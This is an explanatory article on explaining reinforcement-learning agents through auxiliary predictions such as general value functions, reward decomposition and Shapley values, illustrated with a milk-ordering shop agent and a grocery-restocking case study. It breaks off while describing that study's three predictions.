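# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents through auxiliary predictions

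## What is an auxiliary prediction, and how does an agent learn one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have used it to train game players, robots and stock-ordering systems. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its numerical weights alone why it chose one action over another.

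Besides choosing actions, some reinforcement-learning agents make auxiliary predictions, which are estimates of quantities other than their total reward, such as how often a shelf will stand empty, how far a car will drift from the middle of its lane, or whether the current game will end in a win. Most researchers who added these predictions wanted agents to learn faster. A smaller group noticed that the predictions concern things people understand, and proposed using them to explain why an agent acts as it does. How accurate these explanations are depends a good deal on how the agent learns the prediction and where the prediction sits in the network.

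### An agent that orders milk

Take an agent that orders milk for a shop. A few times a day it receives a description of how things stand, the *state*: the number of cartons on the shelf, their age, and a demand forecast. The forecast is an estimate of coming sales that another program supplies as an input, so it does not count as one of the agent's own predictions. The agent responds with an *action*, here an order for 0, 20 or 40 cartons. One time step later customers have bought some of the milk, some has gone sour, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that starts at 1 and loses something for an empty shelf and something for every carton in the bin. (The example is a cut-down version of the grocery store that Kalwar, Shelke and Khadilkar (2023), in *Using General Value Functions to Learn Domain-Backed Inventory Management Policies*, simulated with up to 6,000 products.)

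A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. The main policy is the one the shop runs and whose orders the manager wants to understand.

An order placed on Monday still matters on Thursday, so the agent cannot go by the next reward alone. It works with the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

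$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor, γ, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward that comes ten steps after the next reward counts for about a third of its full value when γ = 0.9 and about a thousandth when γ = 0.5.

The *action value*, or Q-value, of an order is the return the agent expects if it places that order now and then follows a given policy. Suppose ordering 40 cartons has an action value of 7.1 and ordering 20 has an action value of 6.6. An agent that picks the order with the highest action value orders 40. The manager can see from these two numbers that the agent expects a higher return from ordering 40, but not why it does.

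### Predicting something other than reward

Nothing in the mathematics of a return requires the signal in the sum to be reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, made this the basis of a general format for predictions, the *general value function* or GVF. In the form that is now usual, three choices define one:

- the *cumulant*, the signal to add up, for instance 1 for every time step that ends with the milk shelf empty and 0 for every other step;
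- the *target policy* τ, the rule for choosing actions on which the prediction is conditional, which may or may not be the main policy;
- the discount factor γ, which need not be the one the agent applies to its reward.

The GVF is the expected discounted sum of the cumulant *C*, given that the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows τ from then on:

$$Q^{\tau}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, C_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\ A_t = a,\ A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \ldots \sim \tau\right]$$

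If the cumulant is the reward and the target policy is the main policy, the prediction is the ordinary action value. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, phrases the general idea as a question: "if I behave *this* way, will I perceive *that*?"

Suppose that the milk runs out three steps from now and at no other time. The cumulants are 0, 0, 1 and then zeros for ever. With γ = 0.9 the return is

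$$0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81.$$

That is the return of one particular future, and the GVF is the average over all the futures that could follow. If the shelf empties at the third step in half of them and never in the rest, the GVF is 0.405. (Formulas differ in a small and annoying way. The one printed by Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, already discounts the first signal, and the same stock-out would come to 0.729.)

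The 0.81 is a discounted sum, not an 81% chance of a stock-out. A shelf that is empty at every step forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Multiplying the cumulant by 1 − γ, which Graves and colleagues note is common, lowers the maximum to 1 and turns the prediction into a weighted share of time spent empty. Another way to keep the prediction from exceeding 1 is to let the discount factor vary with the state, which recent statements of the formula allow, including the one in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026). A product of the factors met along the way then replaces γ<sup>k</sup>. If the factor is 0 in any state with an empty shelf, the sum stops at the first stock-out and can never exceed 1. The prediction is then the probability of running out, discounted for every step it takes to happen. Sutton and colleagues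 treat 1 − γ as the probability that the prediction terminates at each step, so 0.81 is the chance that it has not terminated before the shelf empties.

### Learning from the next estimate

One could learn such a prediction by waiting: follow the target policy, record every stock-out, add them up with their discounts, and average over many runs. This is slow, and strictly speaking the sum never ends. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, avoids the wait. After a single step the agent has seen one new cumulant and has arrived in a new state for which it already holds an estimate, and that estimate stands in for the rest of the future. Write *v(s)* for the prediction in state *s* when the target policy also chooses the first action. The temporal-difference error is

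$$\delta = C_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t),$$

and the update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way, the step size: v(S<sub>t</sub>) ← v(S<sub>t</sub>) + αδ.

Suppose the current estimate for the milk is 0.5. One step later, the shelf is not empty, so the cumulant is 0, and the estimate for the new state is 0.8. This suggests that the old estimate should have been 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The error is 0.22, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.522. It rises even though no stock-out has occurred, because the shop moved into a state that the agent already rates as risky.

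A real stock-out therefore affects earlier estimates gradually, reaching one state further back on each run. Suppose the shelf repeatedly goes from nine cartons to six, to three, to none, the question ends when the shelf is empty, and all estimates start at 0. The first run changes only the estimate for three cartons, from 0 to 0.1. The estimate for six cartons first changes on the second run, to 0.009, and the estimate for nine first changes on the third, to 0.00081. After enough runs, the estimates for three, six and nine cartons settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

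A real agent has too many states for a table of estimates, so a neural network computes *v*, and the update changes each of the network's weights in proportion to its influence on the output. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (Rafiee, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes this version, along with the usual methods for keeping learning stable, such as storing past experience and repeatedly learning from it. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the cumulants come from the agent's own experience.

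The same method works when the outcome comes only once, at the end. OpenAI trained its agent for the video game Dota 2 on 30-second segments of play, hardly any of which contain the end of a game. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the label for the win prediction is the true result if the segment includes it, and otherwise the agent's own prediction at the segment's last moment.

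An agent can behave in only one way at a time, but its predictions may concern many target policies. Sutton and colleagues point out that the agent's behaviour will match a given target policy only occasionally, and rarely for more than a few steps in a row, so the agent has to learn from these short stretches. The standard correction weights each update by the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. If the target policy always orders 20 cartons and the agent orders 20 a quarter of the time, an update after an order of 20 has a weight of four, and an update after any other order has a weight of zero. The probability under the policy that chose the action is often unknown, for instance when the experience comes from human drivers. Graves and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the recorded actions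 from random ones.

When the prediction takes the action as an input, as in *Q<sup>τ</sup>(s,a)*, a one-step update doesn't need the weights, because the formula already includes the agent's actual order and the target policy only chooses the next one. The target policy can also be defined by the prediction itself, for example as always placing the order predicted to make stock-outs rarest. The update then uses the smallest estimate among the possible next orders, and the agent learns a way of behaving as well as a forecast.

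### Five ways to connect a prediction to a policy

A deep agent passes the state through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs a list of numbers, the agent's internal state. A *head* is a small network that turns this list into a single kind of output, such as the action values or a prediction. During training, the learning algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to an error (the gradient) and adjusts the weights accordingly. Ways of wiring a prediction head into an agent differ in which weights the prediction's error can change and in whether the prediction is used to compute the action.

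The stock-out predictor is a separate network that receives the same observations as the policy but shares no learned weights with it. The predictors in Horde are similarly independent of each other, since they all take the same features of the robot's situation but each has its own weights.

One way to learn an auxiliary prediction is to add a predictor, called a head, that takes the agent's internal state as input. Its error flows back into the layers that produce that state, which the policy also uses. Training minimises the main loss plus a small constant times the prediction loss. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning robot-folding system with heads that predict the chance of success and what the scene will look like 30 frames later. The gradients from these heads all flow into the shared network, and small constants keep them from dominating it.

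A prediction head can sit behind a stop-gradient, which leaves the forward computation unchanged but sets the gradient to zero in the backward pass. The head still takes the agent's internal state as input and learns from its errors, but those errors change only its own weights. OpenAI's Dota agent used such heads to predict whether a hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building. Its win-probability head, however, passed a very small gradient to the rest of the agent for historical reasons. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents with the reverse arrangement, in which predicting random features trains the shared layers and a stop-gradient prevents the main task from changing them.

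A policy can take predictions as input. In the system by Graves and colleagues, one network learns from camera images to predict how far off-centre the car will be, and at what angle to the road, at several discount factors from 0 to 0.97. The driving policy receives those predictions, the current speed and the last action instead of the image. In the shop, the state would include both the stock-outs, which the agent learned to predict, and the demand forecast, which it was given.

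In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020), the agent computes action values from predictions. For each possible order, one network predicts the stock-outs, the waste and any other outcomes the designer has listed. A second network, the combining function, takes only these predictions as input and outputs the order's action value. The agent then places the order with the highest value.

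### From robot knowledge to explanation

Sutton and colleagues designed Horde so that a robot could hold knowledge about its world and check it against its own experience, not to explain agents or help them learn their tasks faster. Each estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches an exactly defined quantity, even if the match is hard to measure in practice. They ran the system on a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound and magnetic fields, where each predictor, or "demon", learned one small fact about how the sensors and motors were related. Their definition had a fourth part, a final value added when the question ends, which later versions include in the cumulant. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) already restates the definition using only a signal, a policy and a time scale.

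In 2016 and 2017, researchers put such predictions to a different use. A network learns little from rare rewards, so they added predictions to give it more to learn from. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added heads to an agent that finds its way through three-dimensional mazes. One head predicted the next reward. Others learned how to change the picture as much as possible in each patch of the screen. The agent learned about ten times faster on average than the same agent without the added heads, and reached 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54%. Jaderberg and colleagues state that the reward predictor served only to shape the agent's features. Other groups had agents predict the depth of the scene or whether an enemy was on screen. According to a tutorial by RBC Borealis, the research institute of a Canadian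 bank, an agent that had to predict depth did better than one that received it as an input.

The predictions that help an agent learn are not always the ones a person would want to read. Rafiee and colleagues trained networks on auxiliary predictions with four target policies, froze what the networks had learned, and tested how well it helped a new agent on the main task. Predictions about the main policy are the natural choice for someone who wants to know what the agent is heading for, but they tended to be among the less useful to the new agent, and in some cases were worse than no pre-training.

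Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, proposed treating general value functions as a form of explainable AI, a possibility they describe as unexplored until then. They argue that a person can inspect what a prediction is about, because the cumulant, the target policy and the discount factor specify it, even though the network that produces the estimate may be as opaque as any other. The manager can look up that the number 0.81 concerns empty milk shelves, under a policy of ordering 20 cartons each time, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, but cannot see why it is 0.81 and not 0.3. A number picked from the middle of a network has no comparable specification. Kearney and colleagues add that the agent should also monitor how far it can trust each estimate.

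This perspective article reports no new experiment. Its central claim is that if the parts of the question are understandable, then so is the subject of the prediction. The parts are not always understandable. One of the auxiliary tasks of Jaderberg and colleagues uses the activity of a hidden unit in the agent's own network as its signal, and a prediction about that activity is no easier to understand than the unit itself. The target policy can also be unclear. The manager can read a rule such as "order 20 cartons each time", but "follow the main policy" refers back to the network the manager was trying to understand. Even if every part of the question is readable, the prediction may have had no part in the choice of action.

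Later work extends auxiliary predictions beyond sums of signals. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in small grid worlds to output a few templated sentences stating their position, goal, current subgoal, what they are carrying, and whether the last action brought progress. The head that produces these sentences sits on shared layers, and training it sped up learning on many of the 60 tasks. The paper also presents the sentences as a readable account of what the agent believes at every step. But most of the training labels come from the simulator's records, so the head learns to describe the situation correctly regardless of how the policy represents it. Only the progress label comes from the agent, based on the change in its estimate of future reward.

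### Faithful, partial and contrastive explanations

A *faithful* explanation reports what actually led the agent to its choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Their example is a component trained on human-written explanations to explain each of a model's decisions in text. Its explanations will sound right, but they aren't guaranteed to describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg add that when a judge relies on such text, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness is harder to check than plausibility because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may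 capture different things.

A *partial* explanation gives only some of the reasons for a choice. In the shop, ordering 40 cartons has an action value 0.5 higher than ordering 20. Suppose this gap consists of 0.7 for fewer empty shelves minus 0.2 for extra waste. "Because the shelf will be empty less often" is then faithful but partial, since it omits the waste. Such an omission is not a serious fault unless someone takes the explanation to be complete. Miller (2017) found in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work from philosophy and psychology, that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event.

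The same review found that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened *instead of* something else. A *contrastive* explanation answers a question of that form, such as why the agent ordered 40 cartons and not 20. The question of why it ordered 40 and not 0 might need a different answer. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller and colleagues (2017) argue in *Explainable AI* that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the answer can omit whatever is the same in both cases. If the rent is due whichever order goes to the warehouse, the answer can leave the rent out and still be complete. To explain why the agent ordered 40 cartons and not 20, it has to cover both the 0.7 and the 0.2.

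## How can a prediction be compared with an action?

Suppose the shop's agent orders 30 units and predicts 0.20 stock-outs. The prediction helps explain the order only when someone compares the two, and people do this in four ways. They read the prediction for the chosen action alongside that action, subtract the prediction for a rejected action from the prediction for the chosen one, look for a pattern between predictions and actions over many states, or follow the prediction over time as the agent acts. Only the subtraction answers why the agent chose one action over another.

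### A prediction beside the chosen action

The simplest display shows what the agent predicts will follow the action it has just chosen. From the order and the prediction of 0.20, the manager can conclude that the agent expects few stock-outs after this order, but not that it placed the order for that reason. If a large delivery is already on its way, the agent might also predict 0.20 for an order of 10.

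Such a display can still reveal a plan. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated taxi to deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, along with predictors for events such as refuelling. They compared two states that differed by one unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and drop them off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel first, at some point in steps 4 to 12, and pick up and drop off the passenger only from step 18 onward. The policy had evidently learned that 9 units are too few for the direct trip, which an observer could not have worked out from a single move.

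### Why a prediction about the state alone is not enough

To explain why the agent ordered 30 units and not 10, the manager needs two predictions from the same state, one for each order. A predictor that takes only the state as input gives the same number, *v(s)*, for both orders, so the two predictions never differ. Ruggeri and colleagues give contrastive explanation as their main reason for making predictions depend on the action as well as the state.

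*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a tic-tac-toe position in which the agent must block its opponent or lose. Both players play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is 0 from every position. A prediction about the position alone is therefore 0 both before and after the block, so it doesn't show that the block mattered. Predictions for each move would show a draw for the blocking square and a loss for the others.

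Someone who has a model of the environment can get around this by using the model to work out which states each order might lead to and averaging the state predictions over those states. This gives one number per order, but any error in the model becomes an error in the contrast.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, the agent ordered 30 units but could have ordered 10. The reward function subtracts 5 for each stock-out and 0.4 for each wasted unit.

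| | Order 30 | Order 10 | Cost of each | Advantage of ordering 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stock-outs | 0.20 | 0.60 | 5 | +2.0 |
| Predicted wasted units | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Both predictions together | | | | +1.4 |
| Difference in action value | | | | +1.1 |
| Remainder | | | | −0.3 |

Having 0.40 fewer stock-outs adds 2.0, and wasting 1.5 more units subtracts 0.6, so the larger order is better by 1.4 according to the predictions. It is better by only 1.1 according to the agent's own action values. Something that neither prediction covers reduces the larger order's advantage by 0.3. It could be a storage charge, if the reward includes one, or an error in the predictions or the action values, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show which.

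In general, write ΔQ for the difference in action value, ΔQ<sub>i</sub> for the difference in the *i*-th prediction, and w<sub>i</sub> for the weight of that outcome in the reward (here −5 and −0.4). The remainder ρ is whatever makes the two sides equal:

$$\Delta Q = \sum_i w_i\, \Delta Q_i + \rho$$

Dividing the size of the remainder by the size of the gap in action value measures how partial the explanation is. Here |ρ| / |ΔQ| is 0.3 / 1.1, or about 27%. At 0%, the named outcomes account for the whole gap. The ratio can exceed 100%, so it isn't the share of reasons left out. If the action values had differed by only 0.1, the same predictions would have left a remainder of −1.3, thirteen times the gap. The agent would have been nearly indifferent between the two orders, and the predictions would have left out most of the reason for this.

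A remainder of zero doesn't rule out omitted reasons, because they can cancel each other out. For example, an omitted storage charge of 0.5 against the larger order and an omitted bulk discount of 0.5 in its favour would together add nothing to the remainder.

### When the sum is valid

The manager has to know the weights. If a stock-out really cost 4 instead of 5, the predictions would favour the larger order by 1.0, and the remainder would change from −0.3 to +0.1. The manager would then look for an advantage of the larger order that the predictions omit, instead of an omitted cost.

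The part of the reward that the predicted outcomes are supposed to cover must also be a weighted sum of those outcomes. Suppose a disposal firm charges a flat fee of 20 whenever more than 10 units spoil at once. An expected waste of 2 units could mean 2 units every time, with no fee, or 20 units one time in ten, with an average fee of 2. No fixed weight on expected waste gives the correct average fee in both cases.

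Each prediction in the sum must also assume the same policy as the action value. The action value of ordering 10 units assumes that the agent orders 10 now and then goes back to the main policy. A prediction whose target policy is "order 10 units each time" includes stock-outs that the main policy would have prevented.

The discount factors have to match too, or a late stock-out counts for more on one side of the sum than on the other. (Anyone who has scaled the predictions by 1 − γ has to undo that first.)

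When these conditions hold and every estimate is exact, the remainder is the difference in the discounted rewards that the explanation left out. Otherwise, the remainder also includes the mismatches, so its size is a less reliable measure of what is missing.

### Patterns over many states

A manager could instead collect a thousand of the agent's orders and find that it orders more when predicted stock-outs are high. This finding describes a habit, which helps the manager guess what the agent will do next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, separates methods that explain a whole policy from those that explain one action. *BXRL* (2026), which is about explaining whole behaviours, draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view of a behaviour as a tendency to take certain actions in certain situations.

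A prediction that rises and falls with an action doesn't necessarily explain it. Low stock raises both the predicted stock-outs and the order, so the two would rise together even if the policy and the predictor had nothing to do with each other. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, criticise an earlier method by Hayes and Shah on similar grounds. That method finds descriptions of the state that tend to occur with an action, which tells people what the agent does but not why.

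The pattern can also disappear when the policy works well, because a prediction that assumes the main policy already accounts for the coming order. An empty shelf that the agent is about to fill may have the same predicted stock-outs as a full one. The manager would then find no correlation, even in an agent that orders purely to avoid stock-outs. The manager would do better to compare the difference between the predictions for 30 and 10 units with how often the agent chooses 30. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the two levels differently, by pairing a summary of the agent's behaviour in selected states with a breakdown of the rewards it expects from its actions.

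### A prediction over time

One can also plot a prediction at each step while the agent acts. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du et al., 2024) presents videos of this kind, showing the rewards an agent expected at each moment of an Atari game. A jump in the plot shows when the agent's expectations changed, so viewers know which moment to examine.

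When a prediction about the main policy jumps, the cause is usually something other than the action just before it. If the policy is deterministic and the prediction accurate, the estimate *v(s)* already accounts for the order that the agent is about to place, so placing it adds no information. If predicted stock-outs then fall from 0.6 to 0.2, the cause is something the estimate could not include, such as a quiet afternoon.

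When the target policy differs from the agent's own, the plot does carry information about the action. Suppose the prediction assumes orders of 10 units each time and the agent orders 30. The estimate did not include the extra 20 units, so part of the fall comes from the agent's choice. The fall also depends on luck with sales, which can be cleanly removed by comparing the predictions for both orders before the sales come in.

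### Splitting the reward into parts

The worked example has a remainder because the reward contained more than the two outcomes the designer chose. *Reward decomposition* avoids this by splitting the whole reward into named types. The agent learns an action value for each type, and these values add up to its ordinary action value.

In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), Erwig, Fern and colleagues subtracted the parts for one action from those for another and called the result a reward difference explanation. Their agent gathers fruit on a grid where lightning may strike. In one state, moving right had four disadvantages compared with moving up, totalling −0.20, but three of its advantages totalled 0.22, which was enough to show that right was better. They call the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages a *minimal sufficient explanation*.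 In the great majority of comparisons on their grid, this set contained a single reward type.

In the shop, the disadvantages of the larger order are 0.6 for waste and 0.3 for the remainder. The advantage of 2.0 for fewer stock-outs outweighs both combined, so "fewer stock-outs" is a minimal sufficient explanation, though a partial one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) adds a second list, the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every listed advantage necessary. Here that list would contain waste.

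The parts must all describe the same future, which depends on the next action used in each temporal-difference update. In an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, the update for each reward type uses the next action that is best for that type alone. In the shop, the waste part would be predicted as if the agent ordered nothing from tomorrow on, and the stock-out part as if it always ordered the maximum. The agent can't do both, so the sum of the parts is too optimistic.

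Juozapaitis and colleagues give an example from a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The agent stood directly below a treasure chest, but instead of moving up to take it, the agent moved right into a wall until the episode ended. The separate parts of its prediction explained why. Taking the treasure ends the episode, whereas the parts predicted that the agent could still collect both the gold and the treasure after bumping into the wall, although its policy collected neither.

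Their own method adds up the parts for every next action, picks the action with the highest total, and uses that action to update every type. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values for the optimal policy when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but a simple network's parts almost exactly matched the true values on the grid.

Decomposition can also expose problems that a single action value hides. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft safely. They found that even near the ground, its choices depended almost entirely on *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. The shaping rewards here were for low speed and closeness to the pad. In the agent trained with the hybrid architecture, some parts of the action value that could only be negative, such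 as the speed penalty, had large positive estimates. The optimiser had produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates had amplified them. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) extended the approach to agents with a separate policy network and also used it to diagnose faulty designs.

The action value can be split by future state as well. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) had an agent learn how often, with discounting, it expects to visit each state and take each action there. Multiplying each of these expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives the action value. The match is exact throughout training if the agent stores the expected visits and action values in tables that start at zero, but neural networks lose this guarantee because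 they start from random weights. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small fixed set of past hands stopped drawing cards too early. Its expected visits showed that it did so because it overestimated how often it would go over 21.

Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover such expectations afterwards from the action values alone. In their example, two routes both lead to a reward of 2, so the value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take. Running the agent in a simulator would still show where it goes now, but that may differ from what it learned to expect in training.

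### Contrasting whole courses of action

So far the rejected action has been a single step, after which the agent returns to its main policy. A manager might instead ask about a different policy, such as "why not order 10 units every day this week?" Van der Waa and colleagues built their method for such questions. They add a bonus to the agent's action values for the actions in the question, and the bonus shrinks with distance from the current state. The resulting policy follows the manager's suggestion for a while, then gradually returns to the agent's own policy.

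The method then simulates both policies with a model of the environment. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms a person understands, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster" in an example where an agent crosses a dangerous grid. The explanation lists the consequences that occur under one policy and not the other. It doesn't weight them, so a reader can't tell how much the forest mattered, or add up the consequences and calculate how far the total differs from the action values.

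Ruggeri and colleagues object that the method uses only the most likely path. If the chance of a stock-out is 40%, the most likely path may contain none, and the explanation will omit stock-outs. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest keeping the full set of possible paths as an alternative. A second objection, that the method needs a fully known model of the environment, seems too strong because the 2018 paper allows for a learned one.

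Contrastive explanations aren't always easier to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that complete explanations of a policy generally worked better for people than contrastive ones when the complete explanations were the same length or shorter.

### Splitting the future into steps

A discounted sum hides when things happen. Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Their method, *temporal reward decomposition*, replaces each value with a list of the expected discounted rewards at each step:

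- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes earn 4 points, and the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. A last entry, which is zero here, covers all reward after the final listed step, so the list always adds up to the action value. Each entry is trained using the one before it, so that the reward expected five steps ahead, for example, matches the discounted value of the reward expected four steps ahead one step later.

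Towers and colleagues found that training the network only on the error of the total did not produce the correct list, as one would expect, because many lists have the same total. For the same reason, checking that any decomposition has the correct sum does not show that its entries are correct.

Existing Atari agents were retrained to predict each of the next 40 rewards separately, and they scored nearly as well as the originals. Their predictions explain the retrained agents, not the originals. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent predicted an early spike in reward if it fired and a slightly later spike if it did nothing, with no difference in expected rewards after that. It would probably have fired a moment later anyway.

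Ruggeri and colleagues' *temporal policy decomposition* does this for any outcome, not only reward. It learns predictions that stop after one step, two steps and so on, subtracts each from the next, and removes the discount. If the outcome is an event, the result for each step is an ordinary probability. The manager could read "a 30% chance of a stock-out on Thursday" instead of having to interpret a discounted sum.

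The sum has to be cut off after some number of steps, *H*. If the outcome at each step is between −1 and 1, this omits at most γ<sup>H</sup>/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and *H* = 30, that is 0.42, while the full sum can be as large as 10.

In one state of the taxi simulation, the agent chose to drive south rather than east. Driving south was predicted to lead to a quick pick-up and drop-off, most likely at steps 2 and 7, but with about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The choice seems reasonable when compared with the predictions for driving east, where the taxi would have had to refuel first and the trip would have taken much longer, with a comparable risk of running out of fuel.

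Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones and judged them accurate. The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001, but the largest error for each event was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it rejected. Contrasting a chosen action with a rejected one uses both predictions, so a reader should be more careful with the contrast than with the prediction for the chosen action alone.

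### Which inputs drove the prediction?

A manager who sees a predicted 0.6 stock-outs may want to know what the number is based on. Beechey and colleagues answer this with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the result. Reveal the inputs one at a time in some order, and note how much the prediction changes when input *i* appears. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

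$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\left[f(B_i \cup \{i\}) - f(B_i)\right]$$

Here *B<sub>i</sub>* is the set of inputs revealed before *i*, and *f(B)* is the prediction when only the inputs in *B* are known.

Suppose the prediction is 0.2 with no inputs known, 0.4 with only the stock level, 0.3 with only the demand forecast, and 0.6 with both. The stock level adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The forecast adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.4, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

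It is hard to decide what the prediction would be if an input were unknown. Beechey and colleagues average the prediction over the visited states that have the same known inputs. An input can then receive credit just because it is correlated with another. In one of their examples, a car follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances printed on them, yet the distance gets as much credit for each turn as the arrow. Filling in unknown inputs independently of the known ones avoids this, but it creates impossible states, such as a shelf that is empty but holds three-day-old milk.

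Towers and colleagues used a different technique, which colours the parts of an image that most affect an output. In the game Breakout, the ball mattered most for the reward expected at the next step, and the bricks mattered more for the reward expected 40 steps ahead.

Counterfactual methods, which *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reviews, also work on the inputs. They search for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, a manager might learn that the agent would have ordered 10 if there had been 20 more units in stock. This is useful, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with ordering 10 in the actual state.

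The inputs that most affect a prediction may not be the ones that most affect the action. In the tic-tac-toe position, no square gets any credit for the predicted return, which is 0 everywhere, while the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the result the agent achieves. An input's credit for the prediction and its credit for the action can even have opposite signs. Beechey and colleagues studied an agent in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where its first guess earned a clue that one letter was in the right place. That clue made the agent's next guess more likely and improved its return, but it lowered the predicted return, because two codes were still possible and a clue of zero would have left only one.

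## What did predictions of stock-outs and waste explain about an ordering agent?

Kalwar and colleagues trained an agent to restock a simulated grocery store, on which the milk example is based, and had the agent predict stock-outs and waste as it learned. They concluded that these predictions can explain the agent's orders. Readers can check this conclusion because the paper prints the orders and predictions side by side as heat maps, but the numbers support only part of it.

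### The task

The store restocks four times a day for 349 days, or 1,396 periods. The agent trains on the first 900 periods and is tested on the other 496. Sales come from a public record of grocery purchases. There are three separate sets of products, with 100, 220 and 6,000 items.

Every quantity is a share of a product's shelf capacity, so a stock of 0.2 means the shelf is one-fifth full. For each product, the agent picks one of 14 order sizes between 0 and 1, nine of which are 0.04 or smaller. Deliveries arrive immediately. An order can't exceed the free space on the shelf, and the combined orders must stay within limits on volume and weight. Kalwar and colleagues set both limits slightly below average sales, so deliveries can't quite meet demand and some products must run short.

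A single network makes all these decisions. The researchers run one copy of it per product and give each copy seven numbers: the product's stock, demand forecast, volume, weight and shelf life, plus the total volume and weight of forecast demand for the whole store. The forecast is an average of recent sales, which they call "a very crude approximation".

The reward for a product starts at 1 in each period and falls if

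- the shelf is empty;
- the stock is below a critical level;
- some of the product has spoiled;
- the best-stocked products in the store are far ahead of the worst-stocked ones;
- the store has refused customers' orders;
- the agent's combined orders exceed a delivery limit.

(An earlier paper on a very similar task, *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Optimization of Online Decisions in High-Dimensional Systems* (2019), subtracted only empty shelves, waste and the gap between products.)

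The agent's three auxiliary predictions are general value functions with these cumulants:

- *waste*, the amount that spoiled during the period;
- *stock-out*, which is 1 if the shelf is empty at the end of the period and 0 otherwise;
- *depletion*, the empty share of the shelf, or 1 − *x* for a stock of *x*.

Each prediction takes the order size as an input, so the agent has a separate predicted value for each of the 14 sizes. The target policy for each prediction places whichever order makes that prediction lowest, rather than following the main policy.

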